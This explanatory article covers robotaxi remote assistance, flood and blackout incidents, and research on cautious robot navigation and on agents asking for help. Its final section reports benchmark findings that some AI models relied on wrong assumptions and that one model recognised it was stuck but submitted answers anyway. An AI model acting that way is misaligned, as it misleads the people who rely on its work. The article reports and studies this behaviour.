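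A person looking at a flooded street through a car's cameras has no more direct information about the water's depth than the car has. Motional's agents, for example, have access only to the car's exterior cameras and sensors. But a person can often estimate the depth from other things in the picture, such as how far the water comes up a kerb or another car's wheels.

Those clues could have helped in the Atlanta storm of May 2026. Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, said her Waymo got stuck three times. The last time was under a bridge, where it took the right lane, which had deeper water, while cars in the left lane were getting through easily. Someone watching the traffic could probably have chosen the better lane.

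On an empty street at night, there may be no such clues. The person should then be able to answer "I can't tell", and the car should treat the water as impassable. If the software accepts only "yes" or "no", the person may guess "yes", and the car may cross based on that guess.

The help in Atlanta also came late. Knudsen said remote staff had to reverse the car out of the flooded church parking area and, later, out of the water under the bridge. Waymo replied that its staff can suggest manoeuvres but cannot drive the cars. Between the two incidents, the car spent 5 to 10 minutes stopped on another flooded road before it got out by itself. The journey, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

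Advice helped the car escape twice, but it would have been more valuable before the car entered the water, because by the time a car is stuck it has already taken most of the risk. A stuck car may also need more than advice, and at the bridge Waymo's first estimate for roadside help was 54 minutes.

### Why some agents can never stop asking

The rule for a single question does not show whether a robot can ask less often as it gains experience. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this mathematically. In the paper, an agent (a program that chooses actions) faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts by itself or asks a mentor, who shows it the action they would take.

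Every action may cause a catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of its chances at each step, so with a 99.99% chance at each step, it would get through 10,000 steps only about 37% of the time. The agent never observes how risky an action was, so it can learn only from the mentor.

Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They proved that if, as the series of steps gets longer, the share on which the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe where the mentor would always avoid one.

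The proof uses a world with many kinds of situation, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous action. An agent that learns which action is safe for one kind learns nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and an agent faces a million situations spread evenly across them but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess for at least 9,000 kinds and gets about half of them wrong.

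The wrong action might carry an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent would take it about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 1 in 77,000. Asking about every kind would take at least 10,000 questions, and in the proof, the number of kinds grows faster than the number of questions the agent asks.

On real ground, a robot that gets advice about one patch of deep mud can usually apply some of it to the next.

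### When an agent can ask less often

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn. Suppose the mentor crosses water whenever it is shallower than some fixed depth. If the mentor crosses at 20 centimetres, the agent can infer that the mentor would also cross at 10.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which a family of rules can produce every possible combination of answers. Depth limits have a VC dimension of 1, because no limit allows a crossing at 20 centimetres but forbids one at 10. Plaut and colleagues' proof covers any family with a finite VC dimension, provided the situations are reasonably spread out. Without that condition, an opponent could keep choosing depths close to the unknown limit, where the agent is most likely to be wrong. If the family meets a stricter condition, a finite Littlestone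 dimension, the proof holds even against such an opponent.

At each step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It usually picks one of many candidate rules at random, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor.
2. It looks for an earlier situation that was similar and in which the mentor took the action this rule now proposes.
3. If the closest match is too different, it asks the mentor.
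4. If there is a close match, it takes the action without asking.

It also asks occasional questions at random, and gives less weight to the rules that disagree with the answers.

The agent limits how many mistakes it makes by learning from the mentor's answers. It also asks about unfamiliar situations and acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues proved that both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero as the series gets longer. A robot applies the same basic idea if it acts normally on familiar ground and asks for help when its novelty detector raises an alarm.

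### What the guarantee depends on

The most important assumption is that experience transfers between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in an earlier situation, the change in risk must be no more than

*k* × the distance between the two situations,

where *k* is a constant. If *k* is 0.02 and the situations are 0.1 apart, copying the mentor adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk. Without some assumption of this kind, the guarantee fails even when the mentor's rule is simple.

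The distance therefore has to reflect danger. A robot that compared only camera images could mistake clear ice for familiar wet asphalt and fail to ask for help. Measuring the road temperature might let it tell them apart, but it needs a measurement like this for every important hazard.

The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because the agent only learns to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor often misjudges the depth of water, the agent may learn to do the same. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent where there is no mentor who almost always acts safely.

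In the model, the mentor answers before anything else happens, but a real car may have to wait for an answer while traffic builds up behind it or the water rises.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor are compared on the same series of situations. On real ground, an action affects what comes next. A robot that drives into a ditch, for example, may get stuck there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such cases. Its agent has to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe, and nobody resets it after a mistake.

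A choice called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, but the agent cannot tell which is which. It cannot try both, so it needs advice or prior knowledge.

Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same place and let each follow its own path. If a robot gets stuck in a ditch, its regret includes all the rewards that the mentor goes on to earn. Some earlier theories compared an agent only with the best it could do from wherever it had ended up, so the stuck robot could get a perfect score, because nothing it did in the ditch would make any difference.

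They proved that the agent's average regret and the share of steps on which it asks can still both approach zero. But progress can be extremely slow. If *n* numbers describe each situation, their limit on the share of steps with a question falls roughly in proportion to

*T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)),

where *T* is the number of steps. With one number, halving that share takes 16 times as many steps. With ten numbers, it takes about 4 million times as many. Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent recorded data at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

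The theory also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation and can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. A car facing water of unknown depth cannot observe everything relevant, and no existing detector of unfamiliar ground measures similarity perfectly.

Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of questions as separate goals, because it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. A robotaxi company has to weigh them, however, when it decides how many people to employ to answer its cars' questions and how often the cars may ask.

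### How robotaxi companies answer questions

In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice but the vehicle still drives itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a request, an available agent with the right training answers it and is then free to help another.

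A signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, an answer takes seconds on average, including the time the agent needs to look and respond. The agent may only have to check whether the car is clean, or may have to suggest a path round an obstacle. Waymo said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies.

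Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff over a car. Tesla told Markey that, as a last resort, its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February it had used the tool only in training. Remote control could help back a car out of shallow water, but not once the car has lost its grip.

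*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published in March 2026 by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reviews the answers from all seven companies. Every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not a good measure of how well its cars drive, partly because the cars resolve many of them alone.

That is a fair objection to using the figure to rank companies. But a regulator needs it to work out whether there are enough agents for an emergency.

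Waymo's other figures put an upper limit on routine help. With 70 agents on duty at all times, they work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The company was providing about 400,000 paid trips a week, so agents could spend at most 1.8 minutes on each trip on average. The true average must be lower, because agents also spend time waiting for requests.

Some companies reported that their cars need less help than before. Waymo said requests per mile had fallen materially. Motional said unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026. This suggests its cars got better at handling obstacles, but the change in share does not show how much the total number of interactions fell.

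Markey's office also criticised the companies' communication delays. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. The office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that limits the delay for remote advice.

These delays matter much less once a car has stopped. At 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which could be enough to hit something. A stationary car that waits several seconds for a person to study a picture is hardly affected by another quarter of a second.

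### When the person is wrong

A wrong answer can be worse than no answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an example from Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car correctly stopped, then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

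Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. But without the answer, the Waymo might have stayed where it was.

The NTSB had not determined the cause, but the agent seems more likely to have simply misread the scene than to have been hampered by a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence. Markey's office had asked about both. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, which no other company in the review allows, but this agent was in Michigan. A slow connection is less likely to have mattered because the car was already stationary.

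The companies also told Markey that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This safeguard works when the car can detect the danger itself, but it is much less reliable when the advice concerns something the car could not determine. If a car asks whether water is shallow enough to cross and the agent wrongly says yes, the car may have no basis for rejecting the answer.

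An operator could require two agents to agree before a car enters water. If each wrongly cleared 1 dangerous crossing in 100 and their mistakes were independent, they would both clear only 1 in 10,000. For the robotaxi facing a 5% risk, asking both agents, at 1 minute each, would reduce the average loss from 6.3 minutes to about 2.4.

In practice, both agents would look at the same pictures. If half of one agent's mistakes came from images that would mislead anyone, the pair would still wrongly clear about 1 in 200. The average loss would then be 4.8 minutes, still less than the 6-minute detour. But the second opinion would double the work, which matters most when many cars need help at once.

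### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that they can go. So many cars asked at about the same time that a backlog of requests formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams.

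Waymo told California's utilities commission that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. The larger figure probably counts stops rather than separate cars, which would mean an average of nearly two stops per car.

People had to retrieve Waymos by hand at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, also described three events that directly affected the fire department's response.

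Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets immediately. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that the phone network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly. Waymo's account shows that it received more requests than it could answer, but poor sorting could have made the delays worse.

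Smith also pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent helps the car at the back of a queue, that car still can't move until the car at the front does. The system therefore has to decide which car to help first, instead of treating each request separately.

The public still cannot check how short of staff Waymo was. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January a Waymo representative, citing trade secrets, declined to give officials the number of stalled cars or a timeline. At a hearing in March, the company also declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have more capacity. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies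 use remote assistance.

### How a backlog grows

Requests for help can quickly form a backlog. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute, the requests keep 50 agents busy. With 70 agents on duty and requests arriving at random, fewer than 1 in 100 has to wait.

If each car now asks three times an hour, the fleet sends 9,000 requests an hour and needs 150 agents. With 70 agents, it can answer only 4,200, so the backlog grows by 4,800 an hour. Even a 40% increase from one request per car per hour is enough to keep all 70 agents busy.

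If each car stops to wait for its answer, the backlog grows more slowly as more cars wait, because waiting cars send no new requests. It levels off when the cars still moving send only 4,200 requests an hour. The table shows roughly where this happens.

| Requests per moving car per hour | Agents needed to avoid a backlog | Cars stopped at any time with 70 agents | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
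| 1 | 50 | 50 | Almost none |
| 1.5 | 75 | 200 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 12 minutes |
| 3 | 150 | 1,600 | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 300 | 2,300 | 32 minutes |

At three requests an hour, more than half the fleet is standing still. After requests return to normal, the agents need about 45 minutes to clear the backlog.

Harder questions have the same effect as more questions. If judging a flooded street takes three minutes instead of one, 70 agents can answer only 1,400 requests an hour. At three requests per car per hour, about 2,500 of the 3,000 cars would be waiting.

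This also shows a gap in the theory of asking for help. In Plaut and colleagues' work, a single agent has its own mentor and only has to ask less often in the long run. A fleet's cars share their human helpers, so even if they rarely ask on an ordinary day, there can still be too few people to answer them if they all ask on the same afternoon.

### What this means for storms

A storm can make many cars uncertain at once, as the blackout did, but their questions are harder to answer. At a dark signal, the cars already had a rule to follow and often needed only confirmation. After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. There is no equally simple rule for crossing water of unknown depth. If a company reduced its backlog of questions by letting cars enter flooded streets without asking, some would get stuck.

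It would be safer to let cars turn back without asking a human agent. The penalty for asking, *C*, includes the wait, so it rises when agents are busy. If the average wait is 22 minutes and a detour adds 6 minutes, the car should take the detour. This also leaves agents free to help cars that have no safe way out.

Withdrawing cars can also help if the operator does it before they get stuck. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the example with three requests an hour, only 1,400 of the 3,000 cars are moving. A fleet of about 1,470 would keep the same number moving, with the other 70 getting help and almost none waiting, so the operator could withdraw about 1,530 cars without reducing the service.

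One answer can also serve many cars. If an agent tells one car that an underpass is flooded, the operator can close it to the whole fleet, so other cars do not have to request help. An answer that the water is shallow enough to cross is less useful, because it may be too deep for another car a few minutes later.

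## How is caution trained when the dangerous ground is missing from the data?

A robot can learn about potholes by driving into a few, but a fall from a cliff may destroy it before it learns anything. Its training data therefore contain many examples of safe ground and very few of disasters. Simulation helps because a simulated robot can fall without damage, but a simulator contains only the hazards that its designers thought of. Training on safe footholds, as Wellhausen and colleagues did, teaches a robot which ground is familiar but not how dangerous unfamiliar ground might be. Kahn and colleagues' robots learned from gentle collisions, but this method can't teach a robot about cliffs because it can't fall off one gently.

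### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

Many robots choose a path by maximising a reward, a score that the designer gives to each type of ground and to reaching the goal. A designer who expects only grass and dirt will score only those two, and any other ground gets whatever score the software happens to give it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a complete definition. In their example, the designer tests a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava.

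The method has five steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that produces good behaviour on a training map.
2. The robot considers many other rewards that the designer might have meant.
3. For each candidate, it calculates how well the behaviour from the written reward would score on the training map, compared with the behaviour that other written rewards would have produced.
4. It raises the probability of the candidates that make the written reward look like a good choice.
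5. On a new map, it draws a sample of candidates and picks the path with the best worst-case score.

The third step assumes that the chance of the designer writing a particular reward is proportional to

*e*^(*βS*),

where *S* is the average score of the resulting behaviour under the candidate reward, and *β* measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards.

Suppose the training map has an 8-step route over dirt and a 6-step shortcut with 3 steps on grass. The robot loses 1 point per step, and the designer writes a reward that sends it along the dirt. If grass carries an extra penalty of 2 points per step, the dirt route scores −8 and the shortcut −12. With *β* at 1 and only these two routes to choose from, the designer would pick the dirt 98% of the time. If grass carries no extra penalty, the shortcut scores −6 and the designer would pick the dirt only 12% of the time. A robot that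 began with both possibilities equally likely now puts an 89% probability on grass carrying the extra penalty.

The training map has no lava, so these scores are the same whether lava is worth +10, 0 or −10. If the three values started out equally likely, each still has a probability of one-third, even if the designer's code sets the value to 0.

Suppose the robot is on a new map with a goal worth 20 points. The direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 10 steps.

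| Value of lava | Score of direct route | Score of detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 24 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| −10 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | 14 | 10 |
| Worst case | 4 | 10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava, and so does one that knows all three possibilities but plans for their average. Only the robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Uncertainty about the reward therefore makes a robot careful only if its planner penalises that uncertainty.

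The worst case also depends on which outcome counts as zero. If the detour counts as zero, the direct route is worth +14, +4 or −6. Its worst case is −6, so the robot takes the detour. If the direct route counts as zero, the detour is worth −14, −4 or +6. Its worst case is −14, so the robot crosses the lava. Setting the starting square to zero tends to keep a very uncertain robot where it is. Of the several reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested, the best was the average ground the robot would have covered on the training map, probably because the new maps were so similar to the training map.

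### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The paper compared how often two robots entered lava, one using the method and the other following the written reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor for each type of ground, including lava, but the designer had never considered what value to give lava. The robot reliably avoided it. In another version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but one then registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the goal. A robot that took its instructions literally could mistake lava for its goal, while the cautious robot went to a goal that both sensors recognised.

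In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square but no label, because a real robot is unlikely to have a lava sensor. The designer valued the goal at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of familiar ground. The robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple versions.

Suppose one of the 50 numbers is temperature, and it is the same on all the training ground. Any weight on temperature then produces the same behaviour in training, so the robot keeps candidates with very different weights. These candidates give a hot square very different scores, and the worst-case planner avoids it. If lava had the same 50 numbers as dirt, each candidate would score it the same as dirt, and the robot would walk into it.

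The method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or goal. If a map has five squares of lava and the classifier gives each one of these labels at random, there is an 87% chance that it labels at least one as the goal. The robot may then head for the lava. EVORA's image classifier creates a similar weakness.

The method also needs at least one candidate reward formula that is close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only linear formulas, and they note that probably none would fit if colour values described the terrain.

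### Avoiding the gold as well as the lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot which avoids lava because its value is unknown will avoid a pot of gold for the same reason. In the example above, lava was as likely to be worth +10 as −10, and the cautious robot gave up the chance of 24 points. A real robot might stop unnecessarily at a rubber mat.

One reply is that the possible gains and losses on real ground are rarely so symmetrical. Crossing an unfamiliar patch usually saves only a detour, but the robot may be lost. This justifies caution near a possible cliff, but worst-case planning applies the same caution to a possible puddle. Worst-case planning also ignores how likely the danger is. A candidate with a 1% probability has a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 and a 63% chance in a sample of 100, so the robot's caution depends partly on how many candidates it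 draws.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main remedy to be for the robot to ask the designer. If the robot could learn the value of lava before choosing a route, it would score 24, 14 or 10, an average of 16. The cautious robot scores 10 without asking, so asking could raise its average score by up to 6 points.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tested this idea on simulated maps. In each round, the robot offers several candidate rewards, and a person picks the one that produces the best behaviour on each of five maps. The robot updates its probabilities and plans cautiously until the next round. In one test, new features appeared in every round, and the robot reached the best possible performance after about 40 answers. But those answers came from a program with access to the true reward, and a person would find it much harder to judge a reward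 from a list of numbers.

Before it had learned enough, the cautious robot sometimes stayed on safe squares and ignored its goal, a problem called blindness to success. Liampas warns that if the penalty for uncertainty is high enough, a robot may choose an action it knows is harmful over a harmless one with an uncertain result. On a road, a vehicle could swerve into a known obstacle to avoid an unfamiliar stain.

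### Planning against the worst of several models

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, did without a written reward. Their agent observes rewards in familiar situations and trains many neural networks to predict them. It then repeats three steps:

1. Draw *N* of the networks at random.
2. Score the current plan under each one.
3. Adjust the plan to do better under the *k* networks that give it the lowest scores.

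When *k* is 1 and *N* is 20, the agent plans for the worst of the 20 networks. When *k* equals *N*, it plans for their average. The ratio *k*/*N* works like the share of outcomes that CVaR averages.

In the first test, the agent labelled handwritten digits. It earned 1 point for a correct label, nothing for a wrong one and 0.25 for asking for help. Suppose three networks predict that labelling an image "5" will earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 points, and all three predict 0.25 for asking. An agent that uses the average prediction for the label, 0.6, would label the image, but one that uses the lowest, 0.1, would ask for help.

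After training on digits, the agent received pictures of clothing and letters. When it planned for each image separately, using the worst case among 20 networks, it asked for help with 89% of the clothing and 68% of the letters, but only 2% of new digits. An agent with a single network asked about less than 2% of the clothing. Most of the letters that the cautious agent didn't ask about, such as "o" and "s", resembled digits. A robot would probably make the same error on unfamiliar ground that looks familiar.

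When the agent had to make one plan for all the images, it asked about only 29% of the clothing. The worst network was then the one that was worst on average over 10,000 images, so a bad prediction for any single image had little effect. A robot facing a strange patch of ground should therefore plan for that patch rather than for its typical journey.

The method also needs enough ordinary experience. With 1% of the training images, planning against the worst network produced no extra caution, because the networks had not yet learned that asking for help reliably earned a reward of 0.25. Similarly, a robot can prefer stopping or turning back only if it already has good evidence that those actions are safe.

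A simple driving game more closely resembled the problem of missing hazards. A car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space in the ditches beside the road, and lost points equal to twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in the test. Agents that planned for the average almost always drove at full speed, while more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

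Suppose one of 20 networks predicts that an obstacle on the road is as bad as one in a ditch, and the other 19 predict no penalty for it. Those 19 networks then predict a score of 3 for driving over the obstacle at a speed of 3, while the remaining one predicts −3. The average is 2.7 but the worst case is −3, so only the cautious agent, which goes by the worst case, has a reason to avoid the obstacle.

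That one network could make the connection because the training data included some collisions. If the car had never hit anything, all the networks might have ignored the obstacle. A robot that has never experienced any drop could have the same problem at a cliff, so training with harmless versions of a hazard, such as a low kerb, may help.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows exactly how each action will move it and is unsure only about the reward. On mud or ice, a robot is also unsure how it will move.

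### Learning from human driving

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, inferred the reward from how a person drove a wheeled robot in a simulated village. The person drove almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with some grass but no mud. The robot then had to cross areas with mud.

A standard learning method gave asphalt a value of 0.57, grass −0.30 and mud exactly 0. The demonstrations could not change mud's value from its starting point, so the robot preferred mud to grass.

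The alternative gave each of the three types of ground one of four values, from −2 to 1, which made 64 possible rewards. It then calculated how well each reward explained the driving. If the value of a type of ground remained uncertain enough, the robot would use the lowest value, −2. Otherwise it would use the average. One version treated all 64 rewards as equally likely at first, and another included prior information about which terrain is better.

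| Test route | Method | Share of path in mud | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 31% | 327 |
| 1 | No prior preference | 21% | 336 |
| 1 | Prior information | 6% | 343 |
| 2 | Standard | 17% | 267 |
| 2 | No prior preference | 0% | 436 |
| 2 | Prior information | 0% | 431 |
| 3 | Standard | 90% | 465 |
| 3 | No prior preference | 0% | 455 |
| 3 | Prior information | 0% | 493 |

Avoiding mud made the second route more than 60% longer but hardly changed the others. The robot avoided mud because of its average reward, which was −0.69 without prior information and −1.25 with it. The worst-case rule played no part, because Ellis and colleagues set its threshold at 0.99 on a scale where 1 means complete uncertainty, and mud scored at most 0.98. Averaging over plausible rewards was enough here because more of the possible values were negative than positive. With a threshold of 0.95,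 the version without prior information would have given both grass and mud the lowest value, so it would not have favored grass over mud.

The robot also needed a label for mud before it could be unsure about mud's value, and the simulator supplied perfect labels. On real ground, the camera software might have mislabeled the mud as asphalt. The version of Lavaland without a lava sensor is therefore closer to the problem of ground that a robot cannot identify.

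### Learning on the job

A robot can also start cautiously and correct its costmap as it drives. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024), in *SALON*, did this with a full-size off-road vehicle:

1. A large vision network describes the ground in each camera image, and the software places these descriptions on a map.
2. When a tyre crosses a cell, the vehicle records the description, its speed and the roughness of the ride, which it measures from its accelerations and suspension.
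3. A statistical model predicts the roughness of the ground ahead from similar records, and becomes less certain where there are none.
4. The planner uses CVaR to turn the prediction and its uncertainty into a cost.

At first the vehicle rated grass as worse to drive on than it was. After less than 10 seconds of driving on grass, it could tell smooth vegetation from rough. It also learned how fast to drive by gradually raising its speed limit while the ride was smoother than expected and lowering it when the ride was too rough.

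The vehicle cannot learn the roughness of a tree this way, because it would have to hit one. Instead, a person clicked on one tree in an image, and the system permanently stored the tree's description with a high roughness. This was enough for the system to assign a high roughness to other trees. The system also treats ground as impassable if its description is far from every group of descriptions in an earlier set of images.

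Over five laps of an outdoor course, the safety driver intervened 3 times when SALON had a strict limit on roughness and 4 times when the limit was looser. In each case, 2 of the interventions came in the first lap. A planner that used only the shape of the terrain needed 23 interventions. A learned system with 100 to 1,000 times as much training data as SALON needed 4, and it was faster, at 4.8 metres per second compared with SALON's 3.6 and 4.4.

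Roughness is a poor guide to some of the most serious hazards. A frozen pond is smooth until the ice breaks, so driving on its edge would teach the vehicle to go faster. Sivaprakasam and colleagues also assume that the ride gets rougher as speed increases, which is wrong for a ditch that a fast vehicle can jump.

Bricarello and colleagues use more varied measurements. After each step, their four-legged robot measures the five effects that its network predicts and attaches them to an image of that spot from before the step, because it must learn to predict the effects before it touches the ground. But the measurements are complete only when the foot lifts off again, so a step that ends in a fall might add nothing to the training data, although it would be the most useful example.

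The tests of learning from contact used artificial grass and two kinds of foam, none of which could seriously harm the robot. Cells the robot has not observed stay unknown, so a robot that learns this way still needs a rule for unseen ground.

### Remembering old ground

A network trained only on recent ground can lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. After a long drive on asphalt, a robot might again treat wet leaves as safe. The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with new ones during training, but a robot has limited memory for storing them.

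When its memory is full, SALON discards an example from the most common combination of terrain and speed. On three test drives, this kept the stored examples 21% to 38% further apart on average than discarding the oldest example did. In *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) also choose a small set of varied examples.

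Bricarello and colleagues keep up to 1,000 recent examples and make sure that they cover different amounts of slip, so that ordinary steps do not crowd out rare slips. They also test each update before the robot uses it:

1. After collecting at least 50 new training examples and 10 test examples, the robot trains a copy of its network on the new examples and up to 150 old ones. The original network continues to guide the robot.
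2. The copy must predict the new test examples better than the original does.
3. On a separate set of old test examples, its error must not rise by more than 0.15%.
4. If the copy passes both tests, it replaces the original.

The researchers played back 951 recorded footsteps five times, each time with different random choices in the training. Of 80 possible updates, the robot accepted 53 and rejected 24 because they worsened its predictions on old ground too much. Without the test on old ground, it accepted 70.

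The extra test reduced the rise in error on old ground from 0.79% to 0.61%, or 23% less forgetting, and hardly affected learning on new ground. But forgetting was small either way, and it was measured on the same examples of old ground that were used to decide which updates to accept. On independent recordings of the laboratory floor, the error rose by 0.80% with the test and 0.92% without it.

The limit also applies to each update separately. If every update used the full 0.15%, the error on old ground could rise by roughly 15% over 100 updates. A robot that works for years would also need a limit on the total change since its original training.

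Lee and colleagues train a second network to invent terrain descriptions like those the robot has met, so they store no old examples. The old traction model predicts how the robot would move on each invented patch, and these predictions become training examples alongside the new data. The system checks how uncertain each prediction is and uses the more trustworthy examples to update the second network. This saves memory, but a hazard the robot met only once may rarely appear among the invented examples, and any mistake in the old model can pass into the new one.

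### Training a robot arm to ask for help

Plaut and colleagues proved when an agent can safely ask fewer questions, but a designer still has to train a real robot to recognise when it needs help. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) does this with a robot arm in a toy kitchen. A large neural network controls the arm from camera images and written instructions, producing each movement as a sequence of small choices with a probability for every option. INSIGHT is a much smaller network that uses four measures of uncertainty about each choice to predict whether the arm needs help.

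The researchers compared two kinds of training labels. For the detailed labels, a person marked every step where the arm's movement did not contribute to the task. The coarse labels recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded. A network trained on coarse labels had to learn which steps of a failed attempt were the problem without having them marked.

| Result | Detailed labels | Coarse labels |
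|---|---|---|
| Share of steps needing help where it asked | 78% | 19% |
| Share of requests that were needed | 80% | 85% |
| First request in a failed attempt | Step 5.6 | Step 7.9 |
| Requests in each failed attempt | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Requests in each successful attempt | 0.71 | 0.12 |

The first two rows use the detailed labels as the correct answers, which favours the network trained on them. The other rows come from a separate test and show the practical trade-off more clearly. With detailed labels, the arm asked for help earlier but made about six times as many requests during attempts that were going to succeed. A fleet that shares a few human helpers could not easily handle that many extra requests, but a single robot beside a cliff probably should ask early.

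Karli and colleagues also tested the network on simulated tasks very different from those it was trained on. After detailed training on all the kitchen data, it performed nearly as well as a network trained on the simulation itself. This suggests that the uncertainty measures transfer between tasks, but all the tasks involved handling objects, not crossing terrain.

Neither kind of label would work unchanged for dangerous ground. A robot heading for a cliff may make good progress towards its goal until the last step, so a person who marks only lack of progress would not flag the danger. Coarse labels need failed attempts, which would destroy robots on a real cliff.

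### Rewarding good questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied the same decision in software in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and, in each, removed three to five necessary facts or made them ambiguous or contradictory. An AI model could ask a simulated person for these facts, but it usually discovered what was missing only after it had started work.

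When given all the facts, four leading AI models of early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. When they had to ask for missing facts, they solved only 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the programming tasks. Some models rarely asked and relied on wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, much as the Waymo in San Antonio detected the flood and drove on. Recognising uncertainty and acting on it therefore seem to be separate skills.

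The benchmark's score penalises both silence and too many questions. It combines the share of missing facts that the model obtains, *r*, with the share of its questions that are relevant, *p*:

score = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*).

A model that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and obtains four of five facts scores 14.5%. It would score 80% if it obtained the same four facts with five questions.

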